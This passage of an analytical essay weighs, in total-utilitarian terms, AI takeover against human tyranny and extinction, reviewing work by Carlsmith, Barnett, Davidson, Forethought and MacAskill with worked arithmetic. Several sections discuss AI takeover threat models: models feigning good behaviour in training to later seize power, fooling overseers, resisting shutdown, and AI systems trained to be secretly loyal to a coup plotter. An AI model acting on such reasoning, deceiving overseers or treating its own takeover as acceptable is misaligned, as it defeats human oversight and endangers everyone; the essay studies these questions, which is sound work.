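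According to the fragility argument, two goals can agree closely in the situations we normally meet, but may diverge when a very powerful agent searches a far larger space of possibilities for the outcome that best satisfies its goal. If they do, knowing that an outcome is ideal by one goal tells you almost nothing about how it scores by the other. This reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy to see people spend their lives in experience machines, so their ideal universe might be as worthless to Yudkowsky as one full of paperclips. Two hedonists might also find each other's ideal universe worthless, if one wanted galaxies filled with one kind of perfect pleasure and the other wanted a slightly different kind.

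Carlsmith calls the idea that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also notes that much of what people want is for themselves or their own families, which gives them reason to disagree about who gets the galaxies. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad object to treating human preferences as the target because some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

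For a totalist, fragility lowers e(humanity) as well as e(AI). If only a very exact set of values produces much welfare, most humans' considered values will miss it too, and human control is good mainly because a few people with the right values will have some resources. That is close to the situation in Shah's model, where 999 of the thousand human values count for nothing. If value is more robust, most humans would do fairly well, but an AI with roughly human values might too. For the gap to be large, value must be fragile enough that the differences between humans and AIs destroy most of it, but not so fragile that the differences among humans do the same. This may be true, since humans have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, but it doesn't follow from fragility alone.

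Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a much better future than a universe full of paperclips, and he is wary of ranking people by what they would do as rulers of the universe. He suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent with so much power. A reader objected that if powerful beings with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, and it doesn't seem to be. The objection is a fair warning against counting every new AI as a threat, but it has little bearing on a takeover, because newborn humans don't have the power to exclude everyone else.

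In a second essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates two worries that people tend to merge when they talk about AIs with "wrong values". One is that AIs will kill people and take what belongs to them. The other is that they will steer the future towards things of no value. To show the difference, he imagines a sect of peaceful, law-abiding, otherwise ordinary humans who spend their own money on paperclips. Most people would leave them alone, but a totalist has a reason to object even to them, because the resources they use could produce something more valuable.

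### How exact the tie would have to be

In a later post, Barnett argued that the usual case for delaying AI isn't really utilitarian. Its supporters say they want to protect future value, but he suspected they mostly want to preserve the human species. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. Critics objected that he was shifting the burden of proof, since the claim that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as ours is a strong one. Barnett replied that he wasn't claiming this. He thought an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse than ours, and that with so little evidence the right response was to suspend judgement.

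In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) called the AI case a "catastrophe of replacement". Because Earth's intelligence would still spread through space, he considered the deaths of eight billion people a terrible but local disaster, and weighed them against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He thought a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

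A commenter named Denkenberger replied the next day that this works only if the two civilisations are worth almost exactly the same. Let D be e(humanity) − e(AI), and let N be the number of good lives in the best feasible future. If a ten-year delay costs a billion lives and cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point, it pays for itself when

0.01 × D × N > 10⁹

For the delay to be worthwhile, D has to be only slightly more than 10⁻¹² if there are 10²³ future lives, the figure Barnett takes from Bostrom. If there are 10³², Bostrom's later lower bound, 10⁻²¹ is enough. If D is negative by a similar amount, the delay is a mistake of similar size. Denkenberger concluded that takeover almost certainly has enormous long-run consequences, whether good or bad.

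Barnett answered that the calculation treats human control as permanent. If preventing a takeover only postpones the loss of control, the gain is some extra centuries of human rule on Earth, a trivial period by astronomical standards. Denkenberger thought it likely that humans would lose control eventually but objected to treating it as certain. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that control, once kept, lasts, and that D is 0.1. The delay still saves the equivalent of

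0.01 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.1 × 10²³ = 10¹¹ lives

which is a hundred times what it costs.

The arithmetic in this reply is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure, and it assumes that no equally small chance favours the opposite conclusion. Prevention could also matter even if AIs are certain to take charge in the end. The AIs of the next century may be better than the ones that would take charge now, perhaps because people will have used the time to learn how to make them better. The comparison is then between two AI civilisations. Barnett asks for evidence that delay would have such a lasting effect, and doubts that it would, because he thinks technologies mostly become safer through use.

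"Neutral" can describe two very different situations here. Imagine one totalist who knows that human control and AI control are each worth 0.2. She can ignore the far future and decide by what happens to people now alive. Another thinks it equally likely that humans would achieve 0.4 and AIs 0.1, or the reverse. Her expected difference is also zero, but if her confidence in humans rises from 50% to 51%, it becomes

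0.51 × 0.3 − 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.006

That is six billion times 10⁻¹², the level at which the delay became worthwhile. She would also benefit from finding out more before she chooses, because her expected value is 0.25 whichever side she picks now and would be 0.4 if she could learn the answer first.

Barnett's own probabilities put him much nearer to the second totalist. In 2024 he gave more than a 30% chance, and maybe more than 40%, that alignment is bad by totalist standards. If alignment has a 40% chance of losing 0.3 and a 60% chance of gaining 0.3, its expected value is 0.06, which is vast. For alignment to be neutral, the AIs' advantage in the cases where they do better would have to be almost exactly 0.45 rather than 0.3.

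Someone may also be unable to settle on a probability. If anything from 45% to 55% seems equally reasonable to her, the expected difference lies between −0.03 and +0.03, and she can't say whether human control is better. This seems to be the most defensible version of Barnett's position. He points out that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over thirty years, and doesn't believe anyone can predict the effects of an AI policy over billions. Saving a billion lives today would decide the matter if human and AI control had equal expected value, but it is far too small a benefit to noticeably change either end of this range. To base her choice on those lives, she needs a separate principle for setting aside consequences she can't predict, and total utilitarianism doesn't contain one.

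## 2025: Whether a human tyrant would use the cosmos better than an AI

Barnett and his critics mostly compared AI control with control by humanity at large, but humanity at large may never get control. If AI reliably does what its owners want, one person or a small group could use it to rule everyone else. A totalist then has to compare what these rulers and an AI would each do with the cosmos.

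### How a tyranny could last

Past dictators died, lost wars or lost the loyalty of those who carried out their orders. A few decades of misery barely change a total summed over billions of years, so human takeover matters to the ranking mainly if it lasts. Bostrom likewise counted global tyranny as an existential catastrophe only if it was permanent.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could make a regime permanent. Someone could write a constitution, or simply a list of their own wishes, and have AI systems enforce it. Unlike human enforcers, who grow old and are succeeded by people with their own ideas, these systems could keep restoring exact copies of themselves, preserving the regime indefinitely.

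A temporary dictatorship could become permanent. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describe a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to find ways to stay in power for another twenty, and gets advanced AI before those twenty years end. Settling space could then make the regime harder to overthrow. They think it plausible that whoever holds a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous, dust clouds can shield the defender, and the defender can threaten to destroy what the attacker wants.

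This makes a permanent tyranny possible, but a ruler still has to want one and build it correctly. If his AI enforcers have goals of their own, he is a figurehead and the result is an AI takeover.

Anyone seizing power has needed many soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. In 2025, researchers at Forethought described how AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to her and to pass that loyalty on to later systems, including those that eventually run the army's drones. A few insiders could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into other people's. They might need only a small part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

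Plotters would also give AI systems an opportunity to take power for themselves. Most humans would oppose the plot, so the plotters would have to rely on AI under very little human supervision, and an AI with different goals might keep the power it seized.

### What training rewards and what evolution rewarded

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compared the two kinds of takeover in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note published in January and revised in May. He wasn't confident, but he was "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad".

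Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Humans fall far short of their own moral standards, while the AI models of the time seemed patient, honest and unselfish. He thinks they differ because the processes that shaped them rewarded different behaviour. Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and it often favoured cruelty too. Society tries to correct this, but it can't read people's thoughts or watch them constantly, so children and adults keep learning that subtle selfishness works.

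AI developers have more control. They choose what to reward, can monitor a model throughout its training, and can inspect much of its thinking. They also work hard to reward kindness and honesty. Davidson thinks AIs get far more reward for good behaviour than any human does, even if developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake.

A model that fools its overseers gets rewarded for it, and this may happen more often as models become more capable than the people checking them. Davidson accepts this, but hopes developers can start with AIs at about human level, whose behaviour they can still check, and work upwards.

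Davidson also posted the note on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* drew dozens of replies. One reader objected that a sufficiently capable AI planning a takeover will behave perfectly in training, whatever its goals, to get the chance to carry it out. It would then earn the same rewards as an AI with kind goals. This is a serious objection, because the comparison with evolution helps Davidson only if rewarding kind behaviour produces kind goals.

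A totalist would also object that Davidson judges AIs by human moral standards. How an AI treats people is weak evidence about e(AI), because an AI could be honest and gentle with everyone it meets and still have no interest in filling a galaxy with happy lives.

### Looking only at those who seize power

Whether a human tyrant would use the cosmos better than an AI depends on the average human and the average AI among those that take over the world. Their ranking can be the reverse of the ranking for the average human and the average AI overall.

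Davidson draws two overlapping curves showing how good the values of humans and AIs might be. The human curve is narrow because we know roughly what people want: happiness, love, games and friendship, along with some awful things. The AI curve has a higher average but is much wider, because nobody knows what future AIs will want. He then supposes that only humans and AIs with values below some threshold seize power. The AI curve extends further into the bad end, so the AIs below the threshold could be worse on average than the humans below it.

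For example, suppose that human values score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and AI values score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 25. If both follow bell curves and only those who score below 35 seize power, the humans who seize power average about 31 and the AIs about 22, even though AIs score higher overall.

Davidson then takes back part of this argument, because whether someone seizes power depends more on whether they respect the law, other people's freedom and the instructions they are given than on what they ultimately want. An AI with excellent goals but no such scruples would also want to take over, since it could do more good in charge. So an AI takeover is strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI obedient, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good values. Obedience may be harder to teach than good values, because letting humans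 switch it off conflicts with almost any goal an AI might have.

In the example, suppose half of AI takeovers happen because only obedience failed, so the AI's values are typical and average 60. In the other half, everything failed and the average is 22. AI takeovers then average 41 overall, which is higher than the human usurpers' 31.

The same correction helps human usurpers less. People who disregard the law often disregard other people too, and Davidson expects someone who takes over the world to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy). An AI might more easily be disobedient and still have good goals, but the same training produces both its obedience and its goals, so a failure in one is some evidence of failure in the other.

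Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Davidson's view is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. The difficulty of alignment affects both how likely an AI is to seize power and how bad its goals are if it does. He thought the view would hold if companies trained models only to predict text, with a little human feedback. But he expected companies to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to succeed at tasks, and thought this would make alignment much harder.

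Another reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where it narrowly fails with worlds where it narrowly succeeds. A nearly aligned AI probably keeps some human values, which supports Davidson, but Sotala and Gloor fear that such an AI might be the worst kind.

A reader who had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent vast suffering, said the question had often come up there. This reader thought Davidson's arguments supported the opposite conclusion, that human takeover would be better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty. Davidson's title uses only the word "might", but other people seemed to be reading it as "will".

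The value of a human takeover also depends on who takes over. One reader imagined AI companies refusing to use a dangerous model but failing to stop someone from stealing it. People able and willing to steal from a large company or the US government are probably worse than a typical company head. Good security therefore makes a human takeover less likely and raises its expected value if it happens.

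### Cruelty, competence and strange goals

Callous people often lie, threaten and kill to get or keep power, and Davidson notes that a secure ruler with unlimited wealth has less reason to do so. But sadistic or vengeful people want their victims to suffer for its own sake, which an AI with alien goals would not want. One reader added many other reasons humans make each other suffer, including religious dogma, envy, tradition and the belief that suffering gives life meaning.

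An indifferent AI might cause suffering in its workers or simulations, but an indifferent human ruler could do the same. A human ruler might also cause suffering out of hatred, and a totalist would weigh that danger by how far the hatred would spread.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion thought a tyrant's cruelty wouldn't spread far, because power-hungry people can have terrible aims for whatever is around them but rarely care much about other galaxies. This reader expected life to be bad wherever the ruler could see it, less bad where messages could easily reach, and pretty good across most of the universe. Another reader asked why such a ruler would let anyone far away live freely when he could send machines to convert all reachable matter into stores of energy and stay alive for as long as physics allows. Under total utilitarianism, the first outcome is close to the best feasible future,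 even though life near the ruler is horrible, while the second has almost no value unless the ruler's own enjoyment grows with his stores.

A few readers were more concerned about human survival. One argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human tyrant to kill everybody, since almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Another replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test that claim. Even Hitler needed other people, the second reader said, and he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with whatever he preferred. The first reader answered that most human desires involve other people, such as wanting their love or fear. The second expected AI companions to be just as satisfying. For a total utilitarian, the deaths themselves hardly change the total, but a ruler's desire for human company could matter if he wants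 people on a billion planets.

Davidson considers competence "a very big deal". A ruler of the universe may face rivals who threaten to create suffering unless they get their way, or a technology that makes it easy to destroy civilisation. There may also be distant civilisations worth cooperating with. One foolish decision could waste most of the future, and an AI able to take over the world would probably avoid it. But Davidson says a human ruler who follows AI advice could do equally well. Anyone who takes over with the help of AI has that advice available, so an AI ruler would have the advantage only if the human were too proud or suspicious to listen.

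The best argument for preferring a human tyrant is that an AI may pursue something with no value at all. Davidson doubts that an AI's goals will be alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AIs both learn, and that developers trying to instil good goals will largely succeed. A critic on LessWrong replied that trained networks often learn goals different from the intended ones, citing a network that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers instead. Another reader pointed out that a ruler is still a human concept, even if identifying rulers was the wrong goal. The critic agreed, but expected goals to become less recognisable as systems grow more complex, and admitted having no strong evidence for this.

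Even so, a recognisable goal can be worthless to a hedonist. Companies were running out of text from the internet, so Davidson expected later models to get much of their training from computer-graded tasks such as games, programming and AI research. These tasks reward whatever makes a model productive. He suggested that a model might come to want steady progress, tidy code and efficient use of resources, or dislike seeing a clock that shows it is behind schedule. An AI that took over the universe with only these desires could satisfy them without creating anything a hedonist values.

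Davidson still expects such AIs to create a lot of value, because they would also have some training in being helpful, honest and harmless. He thinks the mixture will vary by job, with a counselling model getting more of this training than one that runs a warehouse. Developers could also change the mixture. Instead of training a programming model alone with an automatic grader, they could place it in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grade how it treats them.

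### How well models behave

Davidson's argument starts from the good behaviour of the models he knew in early 2025. A LessWrong reader collected experiments that tested such behaviour with simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, cooperated about 65% of the time, and humans 37%. In another experiment, several generations of models could donate to one another after seeing how their peers had behaved. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, learned to cooperate reliably, while groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up giving nothing.

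The reader guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic than the median Western human in such games, and that most other models were about as altruistic or a bit less. But the models had nothing to lose, since they couldn't keep the money and would have had no use for it. People also behave better in hypothetical games than in real life, so even Claude's lead may be weak evidence of how it would treat people when something was at stake.

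Another reader in the same discussion thought the kindness was an act, because the "Claude" that people talk to is a character produced by a model that has also learned from the cruelty in human writing and can be tricked into playing a villain. A defender replied that anyone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person, and asked for evidence that Claude would turn nasty if researchers convinced it that it ruled the world. The sceptic didn't think the current Claude would, but worried about more capable successors. A third reader pointed out that having just taken over the world is so unlike anything in training that an AI's good record might not carry over to it.

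This evidence doesn't settle whether the premise holds for the models of 2026. The games used models from 2024 or earlier, and Davidson expected later training to reward productivity more and kindness less. If he was right, the older models' good behaviour is weak evidence about the newer ones. A better test would give a recent model a long task and something to gain by cheating, and lead it to believe that nobody was watching. A model that passed might still have no particular wish to create welfare.

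### Whether a ruler runs out of selfish wants

One argument is that even a fairly selfish human tyrant might use the cosmos well, because one person can use only so much. Once he has everything he wants for himself, even a weak moral concern could determine what he does with the remaining galaxies.

Economists write preferences of this kind as

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what the ruler spends on himself and y is what he spends on moral aims. The function f is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. The function g is roughly linear, so the billionth happy planet pleases him about as much as the first. He spends on himself until another dollar there adds no more than it would if he spent it on moral aims. Everything after that goes to moral aims.

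Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives an example that fits a very selfish ruler. He values spending x dollars on himself at √x, and spending y dollars on moral aims at 5 × 10⁻¹² × y. His next dollar of luxury adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 5 × 10⁻¹² when x reaches 10²², so he spends anything beyond that on moral aims. If he owns 100 trillion dollars, he spends all of it on himself, but if he owns the equivalent of 10³⁰ dollars, he spends one hundred-millionth on himself and the rest on moral aims.

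MacAskill and Assadi agree that if people decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will serve preferences that no amount of resources would fully satisfy, but they object in *Beyond Existential Risk* that those preferences may not be moral. Someone might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. Someone else might have strong but mistaken moral beliefs, and fill space with temples to his god.

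They also mention the desire to be richer than other people. That matters less under a sole ruler, who satisfies it as soon as nobody is richer than he is. The members of a ruling group of ten could keep competing with each other forever.

A ruler may spend nothing on moral aims if he has a private taste he can never fully satisfy. Suppose he also likes making simulated copies of himself, and each dollar he spends on copies adds 0.025 to his satisfaction, five billion times what a dollar spent on moral aims adds. With the numbers in Forethought's model, he spends the first $400 on ordinary comforts and everything else on copies, however rich he becomes.

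If ten billion people with exactly the same tastes share the wealth, the result can be very different. Acting separately, each still buys copies. But suppose they agree that everyone will contribute to a moral aim they all share. Each dollar that someone pays then comes with nearly ten billion from the others, so its value to them is

5 × 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁰ = 0.05

which is twice the value of a dollar's worth of copies. They therefore buy no copies at all. Out of 100 trillion dollars, they spend one trillion on comforts and 99 trillion on the shared aim. The tyrant isn't any more selfish than they are, but he has nobody to make such an agreement with.

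A tyrant who accepts evidential decision theory might treat his own decision to fund something as evidence that similar rulers elsewhere in the universe, who also value it, probably fund it too. Forethought argues that this could let even a world dictator achieve far more of his moral aims with the same resources. But he would have to take an unusual theory of choice very seriously.

A totalist should object to one part of this comparison, because the tyrant's copies count as much as anyone else if they are happy. A universe full of happy copies could score quite well, though probably below one whose minds were designed for happiness. Temples and collections of empty galaxies score 0. The value of a shared aim depends on what the aim is, since ten billion people could agree on something worthless.

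Wealth hasn't made today's richest people very generous. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting any poorer, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This is weak evidence about someone who owns galaxies, as Forethought acknowledges. By the numbers above, a billionaire is still far too poor to start giving. But those numbers apply only to someone with some moral concern, and people who seize the world may be unusually likely to have none.

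AI advisers might change a ruler's mind. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it. But he might learn what is valuable and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his plans, he could arrange never to hear them. Politicians today tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and to ask them how to carry out plans rather than whether the plans are good.

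### A worked comparison

Suppose that a human takeover has a 30% chance of producing a ruler who ends up using the universe fairly well, for a value of 0.5. There is a 65% chance of a ruler who mostly builds temples to himself, worth 0.01, and a 5% chance of one whose cruelty makes the total −0.3. These figures are invented. The tyranny's expected value is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.05 × (−0.3) ≈ 0.14

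An AI worth 0.2 ranks above it. Greenblatt guessed that an AI takeover would be worth 10 to 30%, but he measured that against human control. When a row in the table raises or lowers the probability of one outcome, the temple-builder's probability changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, unless the row specifies otherwise.

| Change to the example | Tyranny's expected value | Compared with an AI at 0.2 | Compared with total extinction |
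|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | Worse | Better |
| The good ruler has a 45% chance | 0.22 | Better | Better |
| The good ruler achieves 0.75 | 0.22 | Better | Better |
| The cruel ruler has no chance | 0.16 | Worse | Better |
| The good ruler has a 1% chance | −0.001 | Worse | Worse |
| The cruel ruler has a 20% chance and the good one 10% | −0.003 | Worse | Worse |
| The cruel ruler has a 16% chance and scores −1 | −0.005 | Worse | Worse |

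Almost all of the tyranny's value comes from the chance of a good ruler. If that chance is about 42%, tyranny is as good as AI takeover. If it falls to about 1%, tyranny is no better than extinction, even though a cruel ruler is no more likely than before. Selection for callousness among usurpers therefore matters more here than sadism, because it can remove most of the good rulers without making many of the others cruel.

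The AI's score is just as uncertain. Suppose its 0.2 comes from a 40% chance of a civilisation worth 0.5 and a 60% chance of an empty one worth 0. If training on automated tasks halves the chance of the good civilisation, the AI's score falls to 0.1, below the tyrant's. Davidson's conclusion then fails even if he is right about human usurpers.

Some of the LessWrong readers thought that human rule would be easier to recover from than AI rule, because a human can die or change his mind, and usually cares about at least some other people. One suggested that a ruler's descendants might be kinder. Davidson replied that a usurper would ask his AI how to make his power permanent. Davidson's critic agreed, but still thought a human would be easier to dislodge than a superintelligence.

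Suppose that shared human control is worth 0.4 and can replace the tyranny before the ruler has claimed many stars. If the chance of this is r, the expected value becomes

(1 − r) × 0.14 + r × 0.4

which passes 0.2 when r is about 23%. Someone who thinks a tyranny has a one in four chance of collapsing in time should rank it above the AI, provided that the AI's rule is permanent. Someone convinced by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that AI could preserve a regime indefinitely still has to ask how likely a tyrant is to use it that way, and whether he would get it working before he died.

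## August 2025 to January 2026: Ranking futures by degree

A tyranny worth 0.14 wastes most of what humanity could have achieved, so it is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, just as extinction is. But a totalist would give up a great deal to get the tyranny instead of extinction. If many likely futures are like this, sorting them into catastrophes and non-catastrophes discards most of the information she needs.

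Bostrom's rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, does sort them that way. Under this rule, anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In 2003 he had put the point more strongly for total utilitarians, writing that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

The rule works best if futures come in two clusters, one worth almost nothing and the other worth nearly as much as possible. Nearly all the possible gain then comes from moving from the lower cluster to the upper one, rather than from improving a future within its cluster. MacAskill and Assadi call this picture *Dichotomy* in *Beyond Existential Risk*, and add that it must hold whatever we do. Bostrom saw that his rule depended on something like it, and wrote that existential risk becomes a less useful concept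 if plausible futures vary continuously in value.

### The debate of March 2025

The EA Forum held *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025. Readers used a scale to show whether they thought that, on the margin, work to reduce the chance of "our extinction" is better than work to increase the value of "futures where we survive". MacAskill and Mogensen took part in a written symposium with Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development.

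"Our" referred to all intelligent life that originated on Earth. The question was therefore about total extinction, and much of the work against AI takeover counted as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. One voter found this definition so far from the ordinary meaning that they ignored it. The organiser then suggested counting an AI civilisation as survival only if it contained morally valuable minds. Another voter objected that people with different moral views would then be voting on different questions.

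Voters who explained their votes were spread across the scale. Barnett leaned towards improving the future, partly because he put the chance of total extinction this century at only about 1%. Several people who leaned the other way agreed that improving the future might matter more, but doubted that anyone knew how to do it. In the symposium, the main disagreement was about whether improvements would last. One participant thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while another thought extinction was at least as likely.

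### A utopia with a low score

In August 2025, MacAskill published *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse. He begins by supposing that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, and that the futures that avoid this are worth 0.1 on average, where the best possible future is worth 1. Removing the 20% risk would gain 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making all the other futures as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising their average value from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing the risk.

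These numbers are close to MacAskill's own views. He still considers work on survival and work on improving the future roughly comparable, because improving the future may be much harder. A totalist might question his assumption that futures with misaligned AI takeover are worth roughly zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* uses a "common-sense utopia" to illustrate how the average could be as low as 0.1 even for a species that has avoided disaster. A hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would think this close to ideal, but if it occupies only the solar system, a totalist gives it about 10⁻²² of the value of the best feasible future. Even a perfect society that filled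 the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of that value.

Even if this society expands, it could lose most of the possible value without its citizens noticing, since they could all be content and people who were never created can't object. It might treat digital minds as property, so that they live tolerable lives when they could have had superb ones. It might support a few people for millions of years when the same resources could have given far more welfare to a larger population. Or it might ban the best experiences available, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs.

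Moorhouse and MacAskill explain the fragility by treating value as a product of several factors. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021, because of the single low score. They also consider five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, for which the expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9% scores about 0.48.

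For a totalist, some factors do multiply. A civilisation that uses half the available resources, supports half as many minds per unit as it could, and gives each mind half the possible welfare achieves an eighth of the possible total. Other factors on the list, such as diversity, matter to her only if they change how much welfare there is. Independence is a strong assumption, because a civilisation that cares enough about welfare to get one factor right will probably do well on the others. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high as if they were independent.

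The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because none of its factors can fall below 0. If the quality of life is negative, a larger civilisation makes the future worse. A civilisation that produces −0.2 per unit scores −0.1 if it fills half of the reachable universe and −0.2 if it fills all of it. Several people in the March debate worried about such futures. One expected the future to be bad on average, and wrote that reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm.

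In reply to this kind of worry, MacAskill says he thinks people will miss chances to create good things far more often than they will create bad ones. His moral uncertainty leads him to weigh suffering four to ten times as heavily as happiness, but he still suspects that creating good things should take priority over preventing bad ones, though he is far from certain. Another reply, from a reader of the January 2026 paper, is that few lives will be worse than nothing if people can choose to end them, except when someone inflicts suffering to carry out a threat. Workers whose owners won't let them stop would be another exception, and an unaligned AI might own a great many such workers.

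### Whether people would aim for it

A narrow target needn't be hard to hit. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers deliberately build them. Future people might likewise work out what is best and try to create it.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most of them will. People now agree about health and wealth, but they may not in a world of abundance. Past moral progress offers limited reassurance, since anyone raised with modern values will tend to see the history that led to them as progress. Some of that progress also came from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and designers could create digital minds that never complain.

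Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might not want the advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after thousands of years of ethical reflection you would spend the money on strangers instead, but few people would cancel the present for that reason.

They argue that the problem arises whether or not morality is objective. If it is, the truth may be so strange that people learn it and don't care. If it isn't, people who start with different moral views have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has had yet, or about which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

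A reader of the later paper was more hopeful about people who want to do whatever turns out to be best. If such people share their evidence, their ethical views should move closer together, provided their starting assumptions are similar enough for them to interpret the evidence in the same way. This argument doesn't apply to someone who simply wants to help cows or honour a particular god.

Trade could partly make up for a lack of agreement. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion galaxies to the utilitarians, and both groups would get almost everything they want, because the majority's wishes are easy to satisfy. Two groups that each want as much of the universe as possible have much less to offer each other, unless they find a use of resources that serves both. For instance, people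 who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

Totalists are a greedy group, so their share before trading matters a lot. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that people with altruistic preferences are about ten times as common among those who want ever more resources as among people overall. The others who want ever more resources might want them for longer lives, bigger monuments or more copies of themselves.

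Bargaining also makes threats possible. If groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats they can, and good and bad count equally, the value of an otherwise perfect future falls from 1 to 0.98. If the bad counts a hundred times as much, the value falls to 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. The essay treats preventing such threats as important even if it requires large sacrifices.

After working through these arguments, MacAskill estimated the expected value of the future, if we survive, at 5 to 10% of what it could be, up from his 2022 estimate of below 1%. Trade gives a total utilitarian another reason to rank widely shared control above rule by one person.

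### The arithmetic against Maxipok

*Beyond Existential Risk* splits the value of an action into two parts. Compare an action x with a baseline b, in which you waste the time or money. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. If catastrophe is worth 0, the gain from x is

EV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

where EV_x means the increase in expected value over the baseline. The part with P_x − P_b is the *existential impact*, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The part with K_x − K_b is the *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the other futures better or worse. Maxipok attends only to existential impact.

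MacAskill and Assadi show how this can go wrong. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, for good, which would lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. Measure value so that K_b is 1. Then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95, which gives

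EV_x = 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04

Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, although it does five times as much harm as good. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

Someone who accepts Dichotomy can reply that no such government exists, because a 5% loss cannot be permanent. The loss would either disappear or grow until the future was nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi look for reasons to believe this.

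One possibility is that good civilisations might keep improving. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good ones would approach the best possible course over time, much as a planet's gravity captures anything that comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%. The doubts about convergence count against this, as does the possibility of a dictator with an indefinite lifespan, who could want anything from the best future to the worst and might never change his mind.

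Another possibility is that one use of resources is far better than nearly all others. The paper calls this hypothetical best use *valorium*, which for a hedonist would be Shulman's hedonium. If likely alternatives average less than a thousandth of its value, a civilisation that doesn't make valorium is close to worthless.

The best arrangements of matter have to be compared with what civilisations are likely to make, not with all possible arrangements. Most possible arrangements are worthless, but most aren't cars either, and people still make cars. The evidence for this comparison is thin. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which hints at very high peaks. But sensations of light and sound rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between a guaranteed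 ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neutral overall. If you would take the guarantee, you probably don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than your own best. But human preferences may be a poor guide to minds designed for bliss, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

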